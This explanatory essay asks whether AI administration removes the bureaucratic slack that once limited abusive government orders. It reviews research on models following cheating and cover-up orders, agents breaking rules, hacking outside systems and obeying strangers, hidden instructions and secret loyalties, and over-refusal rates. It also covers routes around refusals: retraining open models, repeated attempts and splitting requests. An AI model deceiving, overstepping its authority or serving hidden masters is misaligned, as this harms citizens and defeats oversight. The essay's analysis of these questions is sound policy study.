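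The researchers asked 390 participants, the principals, to write instructions for an agent who would report on their behalf. Some principals asked for honest reports, some for a little cheating and some for full cheating, which meant reporting a six every time. The researchers gave the instructions to GPT-4 and to 975 people, who had a financial incentive to follow them. They later gave the instructions for full cheating to three more models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3.

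A second task was closer to ordinary life. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income and paid a 35% tax on the amount they declared. The tax went to the Red Cross. Full cheating meant declaring no income. In this task, 869 people served as human agents.

When the principal asked for honesty, people and machines overwhelmingly complied. When the principal asked for full cheating, people complied about 25% to 40% of the time across the two tasks, while machines complied about 95% of the time in the die task and about 60% in the tax task. In the die task, Llama complied 79% of the time and each of the other three models 98%. The gap remained when the researchers gave people the instructions written for machines and gave machines those written for people, so it did not depend on the wording.

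Köbis and colleagues then tested guardrails, in this case short messages discouraging dishonesty. One appealed to fairness and integrity in general, another described misreporting a die roll as dishonest, and the third flatly prohibited it. They placed each message either in the system's standing instructions or at the end of the principal's message. The prohibition at the end of the principal's message worked best. GPT-4 usually stopped cheating under all six arrangements, but in the die task the other three models still usually cheated under every arrangement except the most effective one.

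The most effective warning was specific to the task and attached to the order, which would make it hard to use as a restraint on a government. A ruler who wants the abuse has no reason to attach such a warning, so someone else would have to anticipate the abuse and be able to add text to his orders.

Other experiments in the series showed that people ask for more dishonesty when they do not have to spell it out. About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the die rolls themselves. When they told a machine which number to report for each roll, about 75% asked for honest reports. When they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% chose full accuracy. A minister who would hesitate to order his staff to demand money from innocent people might therefore tell a system to recover as much as possible. The system could then make those demands,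 and he could later say that he had never asked for them.

A person who refused to cheat in these experiments lost only a few cents. An official who refuses a tyrant may lose his job or his life, so the human refusal rate might be much lower in a police state. The four models are also old. The experiments show that machines do not automatically share human reluctance, but they do not show how today's models would respond to a deportation order.

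### Requests to hide crimes or watch people

*I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested whether AI agents would obey a company's chief executive who told them to help cover up fraud and violence for the sake of profit. Each model went through the scenario ten times. The results differed widely between models, but in most runs the agent obeyed. Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro obeyed eight and nine times respectively, and GLM 4.7, from the Chinese company Z.ai, obeyed every time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 always refused.

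Many of the agents that obeyed had written in their reasoning that they were covering up fraud and violence, so a better understanding of the order would not have stopped them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which followed almost every instruction to fake die rolls, always refused to hide evidence of serious crime. Whether it followed an improper order evidently depended on the kind of wrong involved, so a single test cannot show how obedient a model is.

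*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) examined requests closer to what a repressive government might want. Between March and May 2026, ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of 55 plainly worded requests about surveillance. The study was meant to show the range of answers a public chatbot can give, so its requests are not a representative sample, and some could have come from people doing ordinary technical work. The 60% rate therefore can't be used to estimate how many of a secret police force's orders ChatGPT would carry out. But a government looking for this kind of help would often have received it from a popular consumer product.

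The orders in these tests came from a company executive and an ordinary user. A model might obey a minister more readily because he appears to have legal authority, or less readily because the order affects more people.

### Staying within its authority

Officials are supposed to obey the law even when a superior tells them otherwise. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested twelve language models in a comparable position. Each acted as a purchasing agent in a simulated company and had to comply with a regulation. Agents broke the rule under ordinary pressures, such as a manager who authorised an exception, a board policy that put cost first, or a user who mentioned a deadline or his own authority. Employees could also persuade a non-compliant agent to follow the rule.

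Some models gave way more than others, and the wording of the regulation also made a difference. But if government systems behaved like this, a leader could often override the law by insisting. An agent that accepts an exception because a manager asks for one would have protected the people on Nixon's list much less than Johnnie Walters did. A subordinate with a convincing story could also talk such an agent out of a lawful order.

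AI agents have also exceeded their authority when nobody asked them to. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that during tests, agents had broken into outside organisations' systems.

An AI agent that goes further than its order is also unfaithful, but this resembles over-compliance more than slack. A tax agency's agent told to trace one evader might search the accounts of everyone he had ever paid. The hope that a machine told to collect a grain quota would stop at the quota depends on the machine staying within its order. The 2026 incidents happened during tests, so they show that agents can overstep but not how often they would in routine government work.

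The ruler would also have reason to worry, because an AI agent that enters a foreign bank's computers on his behalf could cause a diplomatic crisis he never wanted. He might then give his AI systems narrower powers and make officials approve what the systems do, which would restore some bureaucratic slack.

### Who else can give it orders?

A government that rents an AI model depends on the company that runs it. Hussain describes a case from February 2025, when OpenAI banned accounts that it attributed to China. Their users had asked ChatGPT to debug code for a tool that monitored social media for human rights demonstrations and was meant to pass the findings to the Chinese authorities. OpenAI could ban the accounts only after noticing them, and the ban did not stop the users from turning to another company's model.

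Suppliers can also set limits in a contract. In early 2026 the US defence department demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude, the company's AI model, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The president then told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, the department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

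Anthropic refused openly, so the government knew exactly what the company would not do and could look for a more willing supplier. The dispute also put one company's judgement in place of that of many officials. If an agency depends on a single model, its supplier can block an abusive programme more completely than any clerk could. But the supplier, which nobody elected, can block a useful programme just as completely, or threaten to do so to win a better contract.

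A government can avoid these limits by using an openly released model. Once it has its own copy, the developer cannot monitor how officials use the model or cut off access. The government can also retrain its copy to remove refusals it dislikes. It needs computers and skilled staff to do this, and it may have to accept a less capable model, but none of that would stop a large state. Supplier limits therefore restrain a government only while it needs something it cannot run itself.

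The government's AI systems may also follow other people's instructions without its knowledge. A contractor who builds a service on top of somebody else's model can add instructions that users never see. Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) tested this in *AuAu* with 17 models from China, Europe, Russia and the United States, four of which were training stages of one model. Without extra instructions, at most about 8% of the finished models' answers to realistic political writing tasks endorsed authoritarian views. When the researchers added a simple instruction to promote such views secretly, authoritarian answers became far more common in 15 of the 17 models. The exceptions were Claude Haiku 4.5, which refused outright, and YandexGPT 5, a Russian model whose answers hardly changed.

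Writing slanted text is much less serious than helping with a round-up, and the other AI models that judged the answers made some errors. But the test shows that a system can appear to serve one person while following another. The hidden instruction could come from a ruler who wants to mislead citizens or from a contractor who wants to mislead the ruler. An inspector who can read the instructions would find it, but a loyalty trained into the model would be harder to find, because it would not appear in any written instruction and might affect the model's behaviour only rarely.

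Outsiders may be able to direct an AI administrator without getting inside the system. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) found that AI agents largely obeyed people who were not their owners. Such an agent might let a stranger remove a family from a list out of kindness or add one out of malice.

### Can a ruler do without loyalty?

Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. These states control people by threatening them and by inspiring loyalty to the nation or the party. Neither method works on software, which cannot suffer in prison and can only imitate loyalty. An AI agent could undermine the regime, and the regime could not punish it.

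In the small model of supervision, the penalty *F* is zero for a machine that cannot suffer. If the machine has any reason not to carry out an order, such as a trained aversion to it, no amount of checking will make it obey. If it has no such reason, it obeys without being threatened. A ruler needs threats because his officials have purposes of their own, and he cannot rewrite a policeman's conscience. If a machine refuses an order, he may be able to retrain it or replace it with another.

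Veitch's argument is therefore strongest when the ruler cannot predict what his system will do or cannot correct it. The agents that exceeded their authority in 2026 suggest that this problem is real, because even the companies that made them had trouble restraining them. The argument is weaker for a system that sorts tax returns and can do nothing else. A ruler also does not need perfect reliability. He already relies on secret police who might betray him, and he may prefer a machine that makes occasional mistakes but would not try to take his place.

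Some evidence also suggests that the prospect of punishment can affect software that cannot suffer. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, the purchasing agents' compliance changed when they read about another agent that had paid a fine or escaped an audit. The models had learned from human writing and may have been imitating how people react to such news. A ruler could not rely on this effect as he relies on an official's fear, because different wording might change the reaction.

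### Are the failures greater for abusive orders?

For citizens, the most important question is whether AI administrators fail to carry out abusive orders more often than useful ones. There is little reason to expect this from errors caused by misunderstanding or poor information, which affect people in unusual circumstances or groups the ruler already suspects. Agents that exceed their authority make an abusive order more harmful. Only refusals are likely to affect abusive orders more, because a model can refuse based on what an order would do.

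In the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, nearly all the human agents followed honest instructions, and most refused instructions to cheat fully. The machines were much less selective in the tax task and hardly selective at all in the die task.

A newer test of whether models refuse to help people gain power gives more reason for hope. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 American and Chinese models on 576 requests in which the user wanted to gain power without taking it from anyone, make somebody else lose power, or take somebody else's power for himself. None of these requests mentioned an illegal or harmful method. The paper also used 192 control requests that shifted nobody's power but that a cautious assistant might decline, such as requests for dark fiction or for an explanation of how a type of scam works.

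| Type of request | Average share refused |
| --- | --- |
| Gain power at nobody's expense | 3.1% |
| Make someone else lose power | 14.5% |
| Take power from someone else | 23.6% |
| Control requests | 20.3% |

All 24 models refused power grabs most often and harmless self-advancement least often among the three types of power request. They also refused more often when the group that would lose was larger, rejecting 13.8% of power grabs against an individual and 41.3% of those against a whole society. They refused requests set in government more often than the average request, though the control requests showed a similar tendency.

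This is roughly the kind of selective non-compliance that could protect citizens, but how much it would help depends on how often the models also refuse useful orders. Nobody has measured that for government work. The next table applies the earlier arithmetic to several possibilities, with society-wide power grabs standing in for abusive orders and either the harmless requests or the control requests standing in for useful ones.

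| Assumed compliance | Bad ruler | Decent ruler |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full obedience | −40 | 65 |
| 100% useful, 40% abusive (the most obedient human agents in Köbis and colleagues) | 32 | 83 |
| 100% useful, 95% abusive (machines in the same study's die task) | −34 | 66.5 |
| 97% useful, 59% abusive (Martorell and colleagues, harmless requests) | 7 | 74 |
| 80% useful, 59% abusive (the same study, control requests) | −7 | 58 |

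If the models refuse useful orders as rarely as they refused harmless self-advancement, their refusals help citizens under either ruler. If they refuse useful orders as often as they refused the control requests, their refusals still help citizens under the bad ruler but hurt them under the decent one. The control requests probably exaggerate how often models would refuse useful orders, because the researchers chose them to provoke refusals. But police who investigate child abuse and doctors who trace an epidemic also need to make requests that look alarming, and a cautious model might decline them.

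The models' average refusal rates across all four types of request also varied, from about 1% to about 35%, and models that refused more power grabs tended to refuse more of the other requests too. A ruler who wants an obedient administration can run the same test and buy the model that refuses least. He also chooses his officials, but he cannot test thousands of them in an afternoon or be sure that they will behave in office as they did in the test. An average over 24 models therefore overstates the protection that citizens would get from a government that selects its model for obedience.

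A model that refuses an order may also carry it out when asked again. Martorell and colleagues sent each request only once, so they did not measure what a persistent user could obtain. They also switched off the models' reasoning, and in a preliminary check with eight models, switching it on lowered the refusal rate. Like the agencies in Oakland, a ruler can try again, and a model with no record of the first attempt will not be more likely to refuse the second because of it.

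Orders passed from one AI system to another might meet more resistance. When requests in the same study were rewritten so that the user claimed to be an AI agent, the odds of refusal roughly doubled for requests that shifted power and rose less for the control requests. An administration of AI agents could therefore have its own form of control loss, mainly over orders that change who has power. But a government could easily remove it by telling each system that its orders come from a person, and the researchers note that agents might have an incentive to pose as humans.

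Refusal can also help the ruler. *Blind Refusal* (2026) found that language models refuse to help people evade rules even when the rules are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. Such a model would not help a family escape a discriminatory residence law, but it might do a lot to help officials enforce it. Human officials such as Théophile Larue, by contrast, sometimes protected people by helping them get around a rule.

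A model that reports wrongdoing raises a similar problem. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) quotes a definition of whistleblowing as a model's attempt to send information outside its conversation without the user's instruction, for example to government agencies or the media. A model that tells a newspaper about a massacre does what human insiders did at My Lai, but one that tells the police that a clerk has been losing deportation files is informing for the ruler. What it reports depends on whose rules its developers have taught it to respect, and under a dictatorship the developers may not be free to choose.

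## What could take the place of slack?

If AI administration removes slack, a government could replace it with a deliberate safeguard. Lawyers, political scientists and AI developers have proposed at least five. They differ in who decides whether an order is abusive, what drawbacks they have, and how a determined ruler could get rid of them.

| Substitute | Who decides which orders to stop | Main cost | How a ruler would remove it |
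| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deliberately slow enforcement | Nobody, because the limit covers every order of a certain type | Some offenders escape, and officials' biases survive | Raise the limit |
| AI agents that refuse to break the law | Legislators and judges, as the agent interprets them | Agents refuse some lawful orders and carry out lawful abuses | Change the law or its official interpretation |
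| AI models trained to refuse seizures of power | The developer | Unelected companies gain a veto | Use or retrain another model |
| Human officials at chosen points | Each official | Salaries, delay and bias | Choose loyal officials or overload the others |
| Direct access for courts, legislatures and auditors | Judges and legislators | Leaks and political harassment | Cut off access or control the overseers |

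### Slowing enforcement on purpose

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the US Supreme Court considered a case in which police had attached a GPS tracker to a car and followed it for four weeks. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Without the tracker, the police would have needed a large team to watch a car for that long, so they would rarely have tried. The tracker removed this protection by making long surveillance cheap, even though no law had been repealed.

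*Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) argues that governments should put such limits back deliberately. It divides enforcement into surveillance, analysis (working out who did what and whether they are guilty) and action, such as sending a fine. It recommends that a government that automates one stage preserve a proportionate amount of inefficiency and human judgement in the others. A city with speed cameras, for example, could have people review the pictures and hear appeals. In an earlier experiment, members of the team found that software that checked a driver's speed continuously could issue more than 500 tickets during a one-hour commute, on a route that had at most two police cars on any day and often none.

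They also suggest "governors", which are limits on how much a system may do even if the technology could do more, such as requiring a warrant before a wiretap. Unlike ordinary slack, a governor can target particular kinds of action. A government could cap debt demands, arrests and bank account freezes while paying pensions as fast as possible. In Australia, a cap at the pre-Robodebt rate would have allowed about 385 cases a week, so the cases from one of the scheme's busiest weeks would have taken a year.

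The earlier arithmetic shows how much this aim could help. Suppose all of a ruler's abusive orders are coercive, only 10 of his useful ones are, and a cap stops half of all coercive orders. The result improves from −40 to +15 under the bad ruler and from 65 to 75 under the decent ruler, whereas uniform slack made the decent ruler's result worse. The cap would help citizens under the decent ruler as long as fewer than 30 of his 95 useful orders were coercive.

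But a cap on how many people a government can pursue still lets it choose whom to pursue. At 385 names a week, the White House could have worked through the 575 names on Nixon's list in less than two weeks. Slow enforcement therefore protects better against mass persecution than against a ruler with a short list of enemies.

It also preserves the discretion of the people who remain in the process. Hartzog and colleagues acknowledge that police officers can use this discretion to stop members of minorities on a pretext, and that automation could reduce such stops. Governments also have a financial reason to prefer speed. Philadelphia, for example, earned $17 million in fines from red-light cameras in 2013. An administrator can raise the cap in a minute if it is only a software setting, but a ruler would have to change or break the law to raise a cap set by statute.

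### Agents that refuse to break the law

Speed matters less if the system will not carry out an illegal order at all. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) proposes AI agents that are loyal to their principals only within the law, and contrasts them with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever it serves the principal and the risk is worth taking. A henchman can look law-abiding for a long time, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit so that the police have no reason to stop him. It would therefore pass a test in which breaking the law was not worth the risk.

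In one of their imagined cases, set in 2032, a president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill her opponent, and they hack his campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. A law-following team would refuse, just as human soldiers have a duty to refuse some unlawful orders.

The law would have to treat such agents as "legal actors", which have duties but need not have any rights. Critics may object that software is a tool, and nobody blames a knife for a stabbing. *Law-Following AI* replies that if a knife could detect that someone was about to use it for murder, and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. The argument is strongest for government work, because immunity rules and pardons often protect officials from punishment afterwards. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that before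 governments give agents any power, they verify that the agents will obey the law even when told to break it.

This proposal lets legislators and judges define an abusive order, and they have a better claim to do so than a software company or a single clerk. But somebody still has to apply the law to each order. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter et al., 2026) asks whether an agent should follow the words of a statute or its purpose. An agent could try to predict what a court would decide, but judges often leave part of their reasoning out of their opinions, so the training material is incomplete. The agent might also learn prejudices from that material. For example, it could learn that men commit more violent crime and refuse a man's request that it would accept from a woman.

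An agent that refused every order that might be illegal would be of little use, so *Law-Following AI* allows agents to take some legal risk and concentrates on basic rules, such as the core of constitutional and criminal law. An agent built this way might have carried out Robodebt, because the government's lawyers at first warned only that it might be unlawful.

A ruler can get around a law-following agent by changing the law, if he has a majority, or by asking his own lawyers for a convenient interpretation. In their research agenda on AI in the executive branch, O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the US executive branch on the law, needs reform to keep it from issuing biased opinions that allow harmful uses of AI. If an abuse is already lawful, the agent carries it out. The Russian police took bribes to let Jews live outside the Pale of Settlement,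 but a law-following agent would have expelled those Jews.

### Training models to refuse seizures of power

Developers can also train a model to refuse some abuses whether or not they are legal. Anthropic takes this approach in its 2026 constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave. The company reasons that people who seize power illegitimately have always needed "many hands", such as soldiers and officials, and that AI could make such helpers unnecessary. It therefore wants Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, as a soldier might refuse to fire on protesters.

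*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) raises the same worry, that a leader could replace people who might resist him with AI systems loyal to him alone. It also warns that somebody could build secret loyalties into a system that appears to serve the whole government. Such a system might help one person stage a coup while refusing to help anyone else, and ordinary tests of refusal would not reveal this.

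An AI model's trained refusal does not depend on a legislature, so it could survive a ruler who controls one. But the model has to recognise what it is being asked to do. A plotter could divide the work into separate requests for duty rosters, transport plans and draft speeches, none of which looks like a coup. Human helpers can also be deceived this way, but soldiers who find themselves outside parliament at night can see what they are being used for.

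The developer decides what counts as illegitimate, which gives a private company a veto that no voter approved. If a government postpones an election during an invasion, the company's general instructions may not settle whether this is a lawful emergency measure or the start of a dictatorship.

The "many hands" comparison also fails if a ruler can choose among suppliers. He needed many soldiers to carry out a coup, but he needs only one capable model. If six companies offer such models, and each model independently has an 80% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one will help is about 74%. The ruler can also retrain an openly released model to comply. In tests, current models refuse requests to help with power grabs more often than harmless requests, but the rates vary widely, so trained refusal protects citizens only if every model capable of the work has it.

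### Putting officials where refusal counts

A government could instead keep people at the points where a refusal would stop an order. Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that human officials are necessary. In their view, officials can be held responsible because they fear prison, demotion and disgrace, whereas an operator can change or delete whatever makes a machine respond to a penalty. They also argue that officials' different moral outlooks correct one another and make it more likely that somebody will question an instruction or expose an abuse.

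Their framework requires that human lines of accountability stay clear, that officials be able to verify that the systems work correctly, and that governments introduce AI only where it harms neither the faithful execution of laws nor long-term stability. Requiring a named official to sign each arrest order would also restore some of the restraint in Dragu and Polborn's model, because a later government would have someone to prosecute.

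The usual objection is that these officials will approve whatever is put in front of them. Many people trust a computer's recommendation even when they have reason to doubt it, a tendency called automation bias. A heavy workload makes this worse. An official who has to approve 400 files in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and will probably look only for a missing field. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for the failures of a machine he had little control over. Schmitz and Bryson therefore require that a responsible official have real discretion as well as something to fear.

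Officials may be able to check a system's results without understanding how it works inside. An official can compare two documents, for example, and see whether the software has found the differences between them. But checking that a result is correct does not show what it will be used for. A clerk in a German municipality could have confirmed every address on a list of Jewish residents without asking why the Gestapo wanted it. A reviewer who is supposed to stop abuses has to know the purpose of the order and what will happen to the people it names.

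An agency could test its reviewers by slipping files with known errors into their work. If an official approves 18 of 20 such files, his signature is little evidence that a file is sound. But a tyrant could use the same test to find lenient officials, by planting files on supposed enemies and seeing who lets them go.

He would also have far fewer posts to fill. Suppose that 10% of a service of 1,000 officials will carry out any order. The ruler cannot run the service with these 100 people, but he can fill all 50 review posts with them. If the law prevents him from replacing the reviewers, he can double their caseload, so that they keep signing but no longer have time to review what they sign. Human sign-off is therefore the easiest of the five safeguards to remove without anyone noticing. Schmitz and Bryson recommend that testers play the part of a hostile new government and try to turn the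 system against the public. If the exercise included staffing, testers would learn how few people such a government would have to replace.

### Letting courts and legislatures look inside

Officials inside the executive remain under the ruler's authority, so another possibility is to give outsiders access to government AI systems. O'Keefe and colleagues raise, as research questions, whether these systems could send automatic updates to congressional committees, report abuses to Congress, or comply automatically with subpoenas and court orders, and whether AI auditors could inspect a system without revealing its secrets. They do not describe a working scheme.

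Congressional investigators received Nixon's list of enemies only after the election. If a system had logged the request and reported it at once, Congress, which the other party controlled, could have questioned the White House before people voted.

Judges would need time as well as information, since automated orders can take effect before a court can review them. A rule could delay mass account freezes for 48 hours unless a judge agreed to act sooner. But the delay would also give a money launderer two days to move his money if he learned of the order, so the court would need a fast procedure for emergencies.

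Access also creates risks. A committee that can see every tax audit can leak its opponents' finances or press an agency to spare its donors, as five senators did for a savings bank in 1987. If the ruler's party holds a majority, he could leave the reporting system in place and rely on its members to ignore the reports. If it doesn't, he can claim that national security requires secrecy, or disconnect the system and fight the case in court.

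### Can the next government learn the rules?

When a system has to apply a written standard, insiders can study that standard. In *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, Peterson (2026) argues that the rules an honest government writes to control its AI may help a dishonest successor. To defend AI decisions in court, the first government has to turn vague laws into thresholds, standard justifications and records. These create a stable boundary, which Peterson calls the "alignment surface", between actions that pass review and actions that the system flags.

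The next government inherits an automated review system, and a minister's staff can submit a proposal to it, see whether it is flagged, change the wording and try again. They don't have to break any clear rule, because the law leaves many cases open to dispute. A minister who wanted to harass opponents through a regulator used to have to persuade many officers to interpret the rules selectively, and any of them might have disclosed the plan. With automated review, the minister's staff only have to find a version that passes, and can then use it in thousands of cases.

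In one version of the model, the chance that at least one seriously harmful measure gets through and lasts is

1 − (1 − *ρψ*)^(*MN*).

Here *N* is the number of places where the system makes decisions, and *M* is the number of attempts at each. *ρ* is the chance that an attempt passes review and could do serious harm, and *ψ* is the chance that the measure then survives long enough to matter. Suppose *N* is 20, *M* is 10, *ρ* is 1% and *ψ* is 50%. The chance that at least one harmful measure survives long enough to matter is then about 63%. If standard criteria help insiders learn what passes and triple *ρ*, that chance rises to 95%. With *ρ* back at 1%, a limit of two attempts at each place would reduce it to 18%. With 10 attempts at each place, courts that reverse nine out of ten harmful measures in time would also reduce it to 18%, because *ψ* would fall to 10%.

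Standardisation also protects against tyranny, because good records make open lawbreaking easier to detect. Peterson assumes that this benefit shrinks as records improve, while insiders continue to learn more from each additional rule, so beyond some point further standardisation increases the total risk. In his account, the risk falls with records that help outsiders see what happened and rises with reusable criteria that help insiders predict what will pass.

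The argument is a formal model without data, and its main result depends on assuming that standard rules are easier to exploit. Clearer rules might also leave fewer disputed cases, and Peterson acknowledges that the danger could disappear if the number fell quickly enough. But exploiting rules in this way is familiar behaviour. The supervisors in Rajasthan, for example, quickly learned that "exempt days" satisfied the attendance rules on paper.

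Law-following agents and models trained to refuse look especially vulnerable to repeated attempts, because the user can learn from each refusal what to change. A government could reduce this problem by limiting the number of attempts and sending every refused request to an outside auditor, so that a minister's failed drafts would also be evidence against him.

### Is a designed safeguard better than slack?

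Lawmakers can design a safeguard to limit coercion without hindering useful services. Slack was rarely that selective, and in Germany it hindered unemployment relief as well as deportations. Lawmakers can also test a designed safeguard, and people can debate whom it protects. The public had no such say in which Jewish families a Paris policeman would warn.

A ruler who repeals a cap on arrests or cuts off a court's access to the police computers also warns his opponents, perhaps early enough for them to act. But the warning helps only if they can still respond, and in 2026 American agencies lost much of their legal insulation in full public view.

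Nobody has to enact slack, so it can help even a despised minority that may never win a vote for a safeguard, for example when the police lose a file. A ruler cannot repeal slack either, and his older ways of reducing it were hard to carry out. However, AI would make slack easier to remove. A government that declines to design safeguards because slack already exists may therefore end up with neither.

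The people who could enact a safeguard have the least immediate reason to want it, because it would bind them first. De Figueiredo's model suggests that a party has more reason to accept limits if it expects to lose power. Peterson notes that governments gain from automation quickly, while safeguards take longer because they need laws, independent staff and money. After a crisis, a later government may also find it too expensive to undo everything its predecessor installed.

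Combining several safeguards would help if they failed for different reasons. Suppose each of the five has an even chance of surviving a determined ruler. If they survive or fail independently, at least one survives about 97% of the time. But if there is also a 30% chance that he controls both the legislature and the courts, and can then remove all five, the figure falls to 68%. A sixth safeguard of the same kind would raise it only to 69%, while one that did not depend on the same majority would add much more.

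Tocqueville's townships, with their locally elected officers, had some of this independence. Towns or provinces that ran their own AI systems might also have it, since a ruler would have to take over each system separately. But local control does not make an administration less willing to do harm. Prussia's self-governing towns deported more of their Jewish residents than their neighbours did.
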